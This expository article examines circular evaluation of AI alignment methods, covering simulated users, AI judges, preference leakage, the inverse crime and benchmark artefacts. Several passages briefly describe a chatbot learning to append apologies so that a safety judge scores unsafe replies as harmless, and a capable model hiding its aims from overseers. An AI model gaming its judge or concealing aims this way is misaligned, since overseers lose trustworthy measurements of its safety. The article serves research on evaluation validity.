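# Circular evaluation of AI alignment methods

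## What circular evaluation is and where it enters

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want. Testing an alignment method requires people whose wishes the system should meet, questions to put to it, and a judge to score its answers. An evaluation is circular when one of these elements shares its origin or assumptions with the method being tested. The method may then score well only because of what it shares with the test.

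Research on search engines has the same problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes circularity as a feedback loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the designers' choices reinforce each other, and the scores may stop tracking what people prefer. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its evaluation rely on the same language model or on similar prompts.

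### A small case

Suppose a method for fitting a chatbot to each person's taste assumes that taste is a weighted sum of ten scores, which might include brevity and warmth. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on brevity and 30% on warmth would value a reply that scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth at 1.4. They would value a reply that scores 1 for brevity and 2 for warmth at 1.3, so they would choose the first. If the weights were swapped, the second reply would win by 1.7 to 0.6. The method has to work out each person's weights from a handful of such choices.

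The researchers have no people to test the method on, so they write a program that simulates a thousand. For each simulated person, the program draws ten weights at random and computes which replies that person would choose. The method is given a few of these choices and predicts 94% of the rest correctly.

The 94% result shows that the code works and that the fitting procedure can recover weights from very few examples, provided that there are weights to recover. If another method scores 86% on the same invented people, the first method is better at this task. But the result does not show whether a real person's taste is a weighted sum of those ten scores. The test could not include, for example, someone who likes warmth in a correct reply but resents it in a wrong one, because that person's taste does not fit the formula.

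*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of about 94% on simulated users, but roughly 66% and 71% on two collections of real people's choices. Part of this gap is not due to circularity, because each simulated user chose between a best-scoring and a worst-scoring reply.

### Terms

A method's hypothesis class is the set of explanations or functions it can represent. In the case above, this is all weighted sums of the ten scores. The evaluation population is whatever the researchers test on, whether people, simulated people, test questions or models. The generator is the model or formula that produces this population or the training data, here the program that draws the weights. A test is matched if its data come from the method's own hypothesis class and mismatched if they come from another.

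Many alignment methods depend on a reward model, a model trained to score responses as human raters would. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that account for their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

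A rater has a 50% chance of choosing either option when their scores are equal, a 73% chance of choosing one that leads by one point, and an 88% chance of choosing one that leads by two. The formula is also an assumption, since it makes these chances depend only on the difference between the two scores. A team that uses it both to simulate raters' choices and to fit a reward model has built a shared assumption into its test, whatever weights it uses.

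An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. For example, it might read a chatbot's reply to a request for a poison recipe and mark the reply safe or unsafe.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. GSM8K has construct validity to the degree that a high score is evidence of such reasoning. Construct validity is harder to establish in alignment, because constructs such as harmlessness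 have no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

### Measurement theory and AI judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, applies these ideas to AI judges most fully, using a framework from the social sciences. The framework has four levels: a broad background concept (everything people might mean by "safe"), the working definition researchers draw from it, a procedure for scoring it, and the resulting scores. A measurement is valid when the scores reflect the working definition. Random error makes results vary between repetitions and so reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction and so reduces validity. A circular test can therefore be perfectly reliable and still give an inflated score every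 time it is run.

Construct validity has several components, and a safety score can have some without others. The score has face validity if it looks plausible, and content validity if it covers all the relevant kinds of harm. It has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of safety, and discriminant validity if it does not also move with something else, such as politeness. It has predictive validity if it forecasts something observable, like the rate of harmful replies after release.

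Chehbouni and colleagues find that the case for AI judges has relied from the start on convergent validity, meaning correlation with human ratings. They doubt that the human ratings are a suitable standard. They cite SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries whose human raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges score one summary alone or compare two, used scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and sometimes replaced or dropped the original definition of fluency. A correlation between such different procedures is hard to interpret. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found the same reliance on convergent validity in another field. It also found eight measurement tasks, across six papers, for which the researchers reported no validation at all.

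A further difficulty in circular evaluation is that agreement between two measurements is evidence only if either could have been wrong without the other. *Wrong Together* (2026), a paper on simulated users, applies this to populations, where different models may agree because they share an error.

If people disagree about what "fluent" means, a new set of human judgments is also an imperfect check on a circular test. It is still useful because its errors have a different source from the test's.

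### Four points of entry

The opening case replaced the annotators or users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) supplies a ready-made population of simulated users. It draws random weights over ten existing reward models to create any number of users, each with a different taste. These users are artificial, but testing a method on them isn't necessarily circular. The test is independent if the method looks up similar users and copies their choices, but circular if the method also assumes that preferences are weighted sums. Circularity therefore depends on the combination of benchmark and method.

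Circularity enters through test questions when a language model writes them. In 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, a language model wrote at least some of the questions. One example is red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A team might ask a language model for a thousand harmful requests, train a chatbot to refuse them, and then test the chatbot on a thousand more from the same language model. The new requests will tend to cover the same harms in the same phrasing. Any kind of request that the language model rarely writes will be rare in both sets, so a high refusal rate is little evidence that the chatbot would refuse requests of that kind.

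Circularity is easy to spot when a system acts as its own judge. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents in a search. If researchers declared BM25's own top ten documents to be the relevant ones, it would score perfectly, and Dietz and colleagues remark that nobody would accept such a test. Circularity is harder to spot in safety work, where one language model can label the training preferences, supply the reward during training and score the finished system. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a safety judge to class it as harmless. A chatbot trained to score well with such a judge could learn to apologise, and the judge would then treat the apologies as evidence of safety.

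Evaluation can also be circular when the judge is a different model that descends from the one that generated the training data or belongs to its family. Researchers call the resulting advantage preference leakage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, reports signs of a family effect. Its automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. The paper links this to self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Part of the drop may have another cause, since human experts also agreed with each other less about the more capable models.

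Finally, circularity can enter through the models being examined. A method for finding or removing a flaw needs flawed models to work on, and researchers often make their own, called model organisms, by training the flaw in. If that training leaves exactly the trace that the method looks for, the method is almost certain to succeed. Testing on a wider range of models partly protects against this. Anthropic had AI agents develop remedies for ten alignment failures and found that the strongest remedies also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it less likely that the remedies exploited a quirk of one model, but the remedies could still depend on a feature common to all the models. Ruling that out would require testing on models whose flaws arose in some other way.

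### Contamination and ordinary judge error

People often confuse circularity with test-set contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, introduce contamination with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had seen the answer key. A language model whose training data included the test is like the student who had seen the key. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that trained dozens of models on text containing different numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100.

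Circular evaluation differs from answer leakage in that the method may never have seen an answer. A model that has memorised the test questions loses its advantage when researchers write new ones. In the opening case, however, the score stays at 94% even if researchers draw another thousand users from the same generator. Only real people or a different generator could change it. A private test set, the standard defence against leaked answers, therefore doesn't protect against circularity.

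The distinction is less clear for what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, in which the questions are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. They treat this as a failure of construct validity and check for it by renaming entities, altering numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, then reporting how far the score changes. Usage of the term "contamination" also varies. Chehbouni and colleagues apply it to preference leakage, although the harm there comes from the judge's relationship to the data generator rather than from leaked answers.

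Circular evaluation also differs from ordinary judge error, which often has nothing to do with the method being evaluated. Schultzberg (2026) explains why the distinction matters in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* If a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, for both the old system and the new one, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A true gain of 2.0 percentage points is measured as 1.7, which is too small but has the right sign.

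If the judge now recognises good answers from the new system only 87% of the time, and 65% of the system's answers are good, the three-point drop lowers its measured score by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. A true gain of 2.0 then appears as a loss of 0.25. In Schultzberg's example the judge's error counts against the new system, but a circular judge is more likely to err in the new system's favour. An error of the same size in that direction would make a true gain of 2.0 appear as 3.65, and no gain appear as 1.95. Adding test questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

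Unequal error rates do not prove that the judge and the system are related. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) defines the harmless case as one in which, for a given task and outcome (success or failure), the judge is equally likely to pass the attempt whichever version of the system produced it. Even such a judge will miss more of a new version's successes if that version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, so a fair comparison has to hold the task fixed. A harmful link can also exist without the judge preferring familiar prose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake themselves, which inflated the measured accuracy of every model weaker than the judge.

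### Why researchers accept the risk

Human judgment is slow and expensive. In GDPval, experts took more than an hour on average to compare pieces of work on a single task. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model over 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Their automated grader was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI still recommends using experts, but a team that wants to compare fifty variants of a method in a week cannot hire them each time. Zollo and colleagues call human feedback impractical or even impossible to obtain throughout development. Recorded human choices only partly solve the problem because, as Bose and colleagues note, the people in an old dataset are not there to label a new method's responses.

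Simulation also lets researchers check whether a method found the correct weights, which they can't do with a human panel, because they set the weights themselves. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose tasks, such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog, were unrealistic but still drove progress in computer vision. The comparison holds for methods that make no assumption about weighted sums, but it is weaker for those that do, because ImageNet's photographs did not come from the classifiers tested on them.

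Chehbouni and colleagues dispute that scale and low cost justify the use of AI judges. These are two of the four assumptions they find behind the practice, along with the beliefs that AI judges can stand in for people and that they are capable evaluators. They argue that scale leads developers to use the same models to generate data, assign rewards and run tests, which blurs the line between training and testing. On cost, they point to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that researchers once welcomed as cheap and scalable, but where data quality later declined. Their argument rests on a selective reading of widely cited papers, with no new experiment, so it shows that the risk is plausible but doesn't measure it.

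Some tests cannot use the systems they are meant for, because those systems do not exist yet. Dietz and colleagues observe that an evaluator has to recognise the best systems of the future, but anyone checking it can only use existing ones. Safety researchers face a harder version of this problem. They want to know whether their methods would catch a model that is far more capable than its overseers and hides its aims from them. Until they have such a model to study, they have to build a substitute.

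## What theory says a test on matched synthetic data can show

Researchers who study inverse problems have argued about matched tests since the early 1990s. An inverse problem is the task of recovering causes from measurements. In electrical impedance tomography, for example, a technician attaches electrodes to a patient's chest, passes small currents through it and measures the voltages at the skin. A program called a forward solver calculates these voltages from the conductivity of each part of the chest. Doctors need to know the conductivity, which an inverse solver calculates from the voltages. Fitting a reward model is a similar task, in which the raters' choices are the measurements and the scores behind them are the causes.

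### The inverse crime

An inverse solver usually contains a forward solver. It guesses the conductivity, uses the forward solver to calculate the voltages that would result, compares them with the measured ones and adjusts the guess. Researchers can easily make test data by making up the conductivity of a chest and running the same forward solver on it. They then check whether the inverse solver recovers the conductivity they made up.

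Colton and Kress named this practice the "inverse crime" in a 1992 textbook on the scattering of sound and electromagnetic waves. They warned that it makes the inversion trivial and said that synthetic data should come from "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver". Wirgin (2004) quotes these passages in *The inverse crime* and disputes them, arguing that a matched test is not always trivial and can be useful, and that a solver with no connection to the data gives inaccurate answers.

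Definitions of the inverse crime vary in strictness. Wirgin's covers cases where the models used for generating the data and for reconstruction are the same or very nearly the same. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a set of university course notes, uses the term only when the data come from exactly the same discrete model that the reconstruction uses.

### A case with one unknown

Wirgin's argument rests on problems with a single unknown number. Suppose an instrument's reading depends on a hidden quantity φ, which lies between 0 and 1:

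reading = a1·φ + a2·φ²

Let a1 be 1 and a2 be 0.4. If φ is 0.5, the reading is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6. Now suppose that the inverse solver leaves out the squared term and assumes that the reading is simply a1 times the unknown. It will answer 0.6, which is 20% too high. In general, the linear solver's answer is

φ + (a2/a1)·φ²

and its relative error is (a2/a1)·φ. The error is only 4% when φ is 0.1 but 36% when φ is 0.9, so a mismatched test that used only small values would find little wrong. Repeating the measurement would not help, because the reading is 0.6 every time.

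If the researchers had also generated the data with the linear formula, the reading and the solver's answer would both have been 0.5. This matched test would show no error, although the solver's answer is off by 20% for the real instrument.

Wirgin draws a different lesson from the 20% error, which is that anyone who wants an accurate answer should use a solver that matches the source of the data. But researchers can choose that source only in a simulation. Wirgin accepts that nobody knows the exact formula behind real data, and this is a good reason to find out in advance how much error a wrong formula would cause.

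Wirgin's case for the usefulness of matched tests is stronger. Suppose the solver now includes the squared term and so matches the instrument. Given a reading of 0.6, it has to solve ε + 0.4ε² = 0.6, where ε is its estimate. One solution is the true value, 0.5. The other is

−φ − a1/a2 = −0.5 − 2.5 = −3

which produces the same reading, since −3 + 0.4 × 9 = 0.6. Even with a perfect model and no noise, the measurement does not determine the answer. Here the ambiguity is harmless, because −3 lies outside the possible range and the researcher can discard it.

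In Wirgin's other, harder example, a wave reflects off a flat mirror at an unknown position φ. A single measurement of the reflection determines φ only up to multiples of π/k, where k is larger for shorter waves. If φ is 0.5 and k is 10, the positions between 0 and 1 that fit the data are 0.19, 0.5 and 0.81. The matched test also suggests a remedy, measuring again with a wave of a different length. At k = 7 the candidates are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so only 0.5 fits both measurements.

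In the Bradley–Terry model, different sets of scores can predict the same choices. The model predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response's score changes none of its predictions. A matched test would show that we can't tell from comparisons alone whether a response is good in absolute terms, only how far it is ahead of another.

### Legitimate uses

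The simplest use of a matched test is to check code. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, Lionheart's review for a 2003 conference on impedance tomography, describes it as the natural first test of a new program. The researcher generates data from an invented object with the program's own forward solver, adds no noise, and expects to recover the object fairly well. If that fails, the program probably has a bug, or the object breaks an assumption built into the reconstruction.

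Parameter recovery can also show how much a planned study could learn if the model were right. *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data*, a guide for geophysicists, recommends it for designing surveys. The researcher invents a structure like the one they hope to find underground, simulates the measurements and checks how much of the structure can be recovered from them. A team that wants to learn people's preferences could likewise simulate users to find out whether ten choices per person are enough to estimate ten weights. If ten choices are not enough for simulated users who fit the model perfectly, they are unlikely to be enough for real users.

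A recovery test needs realistic noise. The geophysics guide criticizes the many people who attach error bars to their synthetic data but never add any errors. Lionheart warns that a phrase like "5% random noise" could mean 5% of each voltage or 5% of the largest one, which might swamp the small voltages. Lionheart also notes that some software produces the same "random" numbers each time it starts, so a researcher should repeat the test with many different sequences.

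Simulation-based calibration is a check for methods that report their uncertainty as a probability distribution. The researcher draws a true value from the range of values the method assumes beforehand, simulates data from it, and has the method produce, say, 99 plausible values. The true value can then take any of 100 positions in the ranking, from lowest to highest. If the calculation is correct, each position is equally likely, so over 1,000 repetitions the true value should land in each about ten times. If it lands at the two ends too often, the method is overconfident. The test needs matched data because the positions are guaranteed to be equally likely only when the data come from the method's own model. It therefore checks whether the calculation is correct, but not whether the model suits real data.

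Failing a matched test is much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose 99% of the methods that would work on real people pass the test, but so do 90% of the methods that would not work, because the simulation leaves out whatever would make them fail. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.

### What a measured gain contains

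Most papers report a comparison, in which a new method beats an old one by some margin. That margin has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared-structure term + noise

The true gain is the new method's lead over its rival among the people who will use it. The shared-structure term is the extra lead that arises because the test resembles the new method's assumptions more than its rival's. The noise comes from random variation in the sample.

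In the earlier example of simulated chatbot users, one method scored 94% and the other 86%, a measured gain of 8 points. Suppose they would score 70% and 67% on real people, a true gain of 3 points. The simulation then raised the first method's score by 24 points and the second's by 19, and the 5-point difference is the shared-structure term. In practice, this term also includes the effect of anything else about the simulation that helps one method more than the other.

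Simulating more people reduces the noise in the measured gain but not its bias, so researchers become more confident in a wrong number. If the gap between the two methods has a standard deviation of 20 points across simulated people, the standard error of the measured gain is 20/√n, which is 2 points for 100 people and 0.2 points for 10,000. The expected result is 8 points in both cases.

The shared-structure term cancels if the simulation helps both methods equally. If it had raised both scores by 24 points, both would be far too high, but the comparison would be right. The ranking can also be right when the term does not cancel, if the true gain is large enough. But if the new method is actually 2 points worse and the term adds 5 points in its favor, it appears to be 3 points better.

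Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) relied on this kind of cancellation in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*. They trained neural networks to repair images and varied only the loss function, the formula that measures a network's error during training. In one task, the networks sharpened images that the researchers had blurred and shrunk. The same process produced the training and test images, and the researchers concede that this could count as the inverse crime. They argue that a different process might lower the scores but should not change the ranking of the loss functions.

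The researchers checked this by widening the blur in the test images from 3 pixels to 5. The loss functions included ℓ1, which averages the pixels' absolute errors, ℓ2, which averages the squared errors, and Mix, which combines ℓ1 with an index of perceived similarity called MS-SSIM. The scores below are MS-SSIM values, where 1 means that two images are identical.

| Loss function | 3-pixel blur | 5-pixel blur | Drop |
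|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0.9829 | 0.9752 | 0.0077 |
| ℓ1 | 0.9826 | 0.9744 | 0.0082 |
| ℓ2 | 0.9816 | 0.9748 | 0.0068 |

Mix stayed first, as the defence predicts. However, ℓ1 and ℓ2 swapped places, which the paper does not mention. The differences are tiny and have no error bars, so the swap may be due to chance. The check was also mild, since it changed only one setting of the blur.

Mix has another link to this test, because MS-SSIM is both part of its loss function and the score in the table. That link probably doesn't explain its success, since Mix also came first on the eight other quality measures in the original test. Training on a measure also doesn't guarantee the best score on it, because in a separate task the network trained with ℓ1 beat the one trained with ℓ2 on the ℓ2 measure.

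### A measured case from causal discovery

Causal discovery tries to work out from a table of measurements which variables cause which. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Researchers seldom know the true graph behind real data, so they mostly test their algorithms on simulations. They often draw a random graph and give each arrow a random positive or negative weight between 0.5 and 2 in size. They then compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise.

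*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that in data simulated with this recipe, the variances reveal much of the causal structure. Each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. If A causes B and B causes C, with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 throughout, the three variances are 1, 3.25 and about 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. The paper defines varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Chance level is 0.5, and the simulated data averaged above 0.94.

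Some algorithms exploit this pattern even though their designers didn't intend them to. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. For A and B above, the graph in which A causes B has an error of 1 for A, which the graph leaves unexplained, plus 1 for the part of B that A doesn't predict, for a total of 2. The reversed graph has an error of 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so NOTEARS would choose the correct graph. But if A is recorded in units ten times smaller, so that its values are ten times larger, the totals become 101 and 34, and NOTEARS would choose the reversed graph even though the causal relationship hasn't changed.

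To measure the effect, Reisach and colleagues simulated graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 samples per dataset and ten repetitions of each setting. They ran each algorithm on the raw data and on a copy standardised to give every variable a variance of 1. They also wrote a deliberately naive algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to decide which arrows to keep.

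On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, another leading algorithm. NOTEARS did far worse on standardised data, as did GOLEM-EV, the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable. In a separate test on chains of ten variables, sorting by variance found the chain's direction 99.38% of the time on raw data and 50.02% on standardised data, which is no better than guessing.

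GOLEM-NV, the version that allows unequal noise, performed better when the data were standardised. The raw data had therefore helped some methods and hurt GOLEM-NV, so the shared-structure term could not cancel.

The pattern was also much weaker in a real dataset of 853 measurements of 11 signalling proteins. Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57, and a follow-up, *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023), reports 0.65. No algorithm dominated on the protein data, and most did about as well as ordering the variables at random or returning an empty graph.

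### The reply and later work

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the explanation. Ng and Zhang helped create GOLEM. The researchers built a three-variable example in which the variances reveal the causal order perfectly, and simulated it 100 times with a million samples each. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV returned the same wrong graph every time, so high varsortability does not guarantee success.

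They offer another reason for the collapse on standardised data. The theory behind NOTEARS assumes that all variables have roughly equal noise. Rescaling destroys this equality, so no algorithm that assumes it should do well on the rescaled data. In simulated graphs of 50 variables with an average of four connections each, the largest noise variance after standardisation was about 2,079 times the smallest.

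This changes the explanation for the drop in scores, but the benchmark still has the same problem. Under either explanation, NOTEARS did well because the simulated data came in units that suited it, and real data may not. The reply shows that the standardised score is a poor estimate of the true one. Standardising both removes a helpful pattern and breaks an assumption, so the standardised score could understate how well NOTEARS would perform on real variables with a common scale and similar noise.

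Ng and colleagues also show how informative failure on a matched test can be. They gave GOLEM-NV a million samples from the kind of model it assumes. It made about 120 errors per graph, whereas an empty graph would have had 50 and an older algorithm, FGES, made fewer than one. When GOLEM-NV started its search from FGES's solution, it did about as well as FGES. This suggests that the failure came from its search procedure, which seems to get stuck on poor solutions, rather than from its assumptions.

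Other researchers have tried to build simulations without such clues and found it difficult. Reisach and colleagues had already shown that standardising is not enough. In a chain, the correlation between neighbours tends to grow along the causal order, and a rule based on this found the direction of standardised ten-variable chains 96.97% of the time. The 2023 follow-up describes a related clue, called R²-sortability, that does not depend on units. How well the other variables predict a given variable can reveal its place in the causal order. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that R²-sortability is harder to prevent than varsortability and presents a generator that reduces it. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) presents another generator, whose R²-sortability is close to the neutral value of 0.5.

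However, a neutral simulation is not necessarily realistic. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites measurements that place two real datasets at opposite extremes of sortability. One dataset records river flows, and the other comes from a physical apparatus whose causal links the researchers control.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that removing one artefact introduces another. They find that the 2024 generator with neutral R²-sortability confines the simulated models to a smaller region, where some real dependencies are so faint that they are hard for algorithms to detect. They conjecture that no benchmark can avoid this problem, because any restriction on the simulated models will favour some algorithms over others.

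They also give an example in which changing the generator reversed the ranking of two algorithms. FLOP finds a set of graphs that fit the data equally well, and the researchers picked one of these at random. DirectLiNGAM uses the shape of the noise to determine the direction of every arrow. On random graphs of 50 variables, FLOP did better even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, because the sets were so small that picking at random lost little accuracy. The researchers then switched to simple chains and kept the noise and sample size the same. With chains, 50 different graphs fitted the data equally well, and DirectLiNGAM did better.

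### An independent forward model

Lionheart's remedy for the inverse crime is to generate the test data with an independent forward model, or at least with a different mesh. Programs for impedance tomography divide the body into small cells and treat the conductivity as constant within each one. Lionheart recommends simulating the data on a much finer mesh whose cells do not fit exactly inside the solver's coarser ones. If they did, a simulated organ's edges might coincide with the solver's cell boundaries, which would make the organ unusually easy to recover. Lionheart also recommends blind trials to prevent researchers from cheating by adjusting a program's settings until the image looks right.

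Changing the mesh between simulation and reconstruction tests only the division into cells, since both programs still solve the same equations. Many early studies of impedance tomography treated the body as a flat slice, although current spreads through it in three dimensions. Lionheart reports that this simplification puts features in the wrong place and distorts their shape. A team that simulated flat bodies on one mesh and reconstructed them on another would never have noticed these errors without testing on a three-dimensional forward model or a real object. Drawing simulated chatbot users' weights from a different distribution is like changing the mesh, because each user's taste is still a weighted sum.

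Some methods give accurate results even when they assume the wrong physics. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (Kaasalainen and Ďurech, 2020) reviews ways to infer an asteroid's shape and spin from changes in its brightness. In one test, researchers measured the brightness of a model asteroid of known shape in a laboratory. The inverse solver used an incorrect description of how the surface scatters light, but it still recovered the shape and spin well. Theory had predicted this, since moderate errors in the scattering description cause only moderate errors in the shape. The incorrect description also fitted the measurements exactly, so the fit gave no sign that it was wrong.

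## Simulated annotators drawn from the method's own model of preference

Researchers who simulate annotators have to decide what each annotator wants and how those wants lead to a choice. Many alignment methods make assumptions about the same two things, so a simulation can easily share the assumptions of the method it is used to test. Several teams have tested a method on both simulated and real people, so we can compare the results.

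### How PersonalLLM makes a user

Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, respond to each. They wanted all eight responses to be good, so that choosing between them would be a matter of taste. They then scored every response with ten existing reward models.

A simulated user is a list of ten weights that add up to 1. The user's score for a response y to a prompt x is

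R(x, y) = w1·RM1(x, y) + w2·RM2(x, y) + … + w10·RM10(x, y)

where RM1 to RM10 are the ten reward models' scores. The user prefers whichever response has the higher total.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how even the shares are. If α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight goes to one reward model, so the population consists of about ten types of user. As α grows, the weights even out and the users agree more.

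Zollo and colleagues also tried a more common approach of giving a model a description of a person and asking which response that person would prefer. With 500 such descriptions, one response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts. With weighted users, this happened on only about half of prompts. The researchers count the extra disagreement as an advantage, since a population that always agrees gives a personalised system nothing to learn.

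The simulated users were compared with people using OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from the American public. The score is 1 minus a measure of distance between the two groups' answers. The simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. This is some evidence that the simulated population as a whole is plausible, but little evidence about individuals. The score would be perfect if the same share of people and simulated users chose each answer to every question, even if no real person gave the same combination of answers as any simulated user. The check therefore doesn't show whether one person's taste is a weighted sum.

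### LoRe's users have the same form

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, assumes that each user's reward function is a weighted average of several shared basis rewards. Each basis reward is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for a response just before its final score. A user's weights on the basis rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1. LoRe learns the basis rewards and the training users' weights together, choosing the values that make those users' recorded choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. For a new user, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and learns only the weights, so a few choices can be enough.

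A LoRe user's score for a response is thus w1·B1 + w2·B2 + …, where B1, B2 and so on are the basis rewards. This is PersonalLLM's formula with learned rewards in place of the ten given ones. LoRe doesn't have to find the original rewards to describe a user correctly. Suppose there are only two reward models, and a simulated user puts 80% of the weight on the first and 20% on the second. Response P scores 4 and 1, and response Q scores 2 and 5. The user's totals are

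P: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4
Q: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6

Suppose LoRe has learned a first basis reward equal to the first reward model and a second equal to the average of the two. P now scores 4 and 2.5, and Q scores 2 and 3.5. If LoRe gives this user weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are

P: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.4
Q: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.6

The two descriptions are equivalent for every possible response, because 0.6 of the first reward model plus 0.4 of the average equals 0.8 of the first plus 0.2 of the second.

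LoRe's model does not quite match the simulated users, because it builds its basis from one reward model's 4,096 internal numbers, whereas PersonalLLM's users depend on ten separate reward models. LoRe can reproduce a user exactly only if weighted sums of those numbers can reproduce the ten models' scores. A strict definition of the inverse crime would therefore exclude this test, although the simulation still guarantees that a weighted sum is the right form for a model of each user's preferences.

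### LoRe on simulated and real people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM users and on two sets of human choices. One set, PRISM, records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked with 21 language models. The other comes from annotators who chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The baseline is a single Bradley–Terry reward model for all users, trained on the same 4,096 numbers. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for users not in the training data.

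| Test population | One model for everybody | LoRe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4 | 93.3 | 6.9 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 87.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 93.1 | 96.1 | 3.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 10.0 |
| Reddit, 100 choices per training user | 60.0 | 66.2 | 6.2 |
| Reddit, 150 choices per training user | 64.3 | 66.7 | 2.4 |

LoRe is 22 to 27 points less accurate on people than on the most diverse simulated users. It still beats the baseline on people, and its lead on PRISM is larger than in any of the simulations. Using the simulation only to decide whether LoRe beats a single reward model would therefore have given the right answer.

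Whether the simulation exaggerated LoRe's lead depends on the measure. In percentage points, the simulated lead was smaller than the lead on PRISM, but the baseline was wrong about only 13.6% of the simulated choices, which left little room for improvement. LoRe removed about half of those errors, compared with a quarter of the errors on PRISM and less than a sixth on Reddit with 100 choices per user. The share of errors removed understates LoRe's performance on the human data, because some human choices are inconsistent and no method could predict them.

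LoRe's lead over other personalised methods is less stable. The simulation correctly ranked LoRe first but was a poor guide to the size of its lead. Bose and colleagues also tested VPL, which summarises a user's past choices as a latent code, and PAL, which represents a user by an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. On the most diverse simulated users, both scored 86.5%, nearly seven points behind LoRe. On Reddit with 100 choices, PAL reached 64.9%, 1.3 points behind LoRe, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On PRISM, both VPL and PAL did worse than the baseline.

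Bose and colleagues produced all of these figures. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) provides partial outside support for the PRISM baseline. Singh, Hsu and colleagues trained a different non-personalised method on PRISM, which predicted 61.7% of choices. Their personalised method predicted 82.8%, which suggests that individual differences in PRISM are quite predictable. The two teams used different models and may have divided the data differently, so these results are not a fair comparison of FSPO and LoRe.

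### Why the scores fell

Circularity doesn't explain all of LoRe's 22.3-point drop between the most diverse simulated users and PRISM. The baseline fell by 25.4 points, even though it doesn't assume that each user has a personal weighted sum, so most of the drop must have causes that affect both methods.

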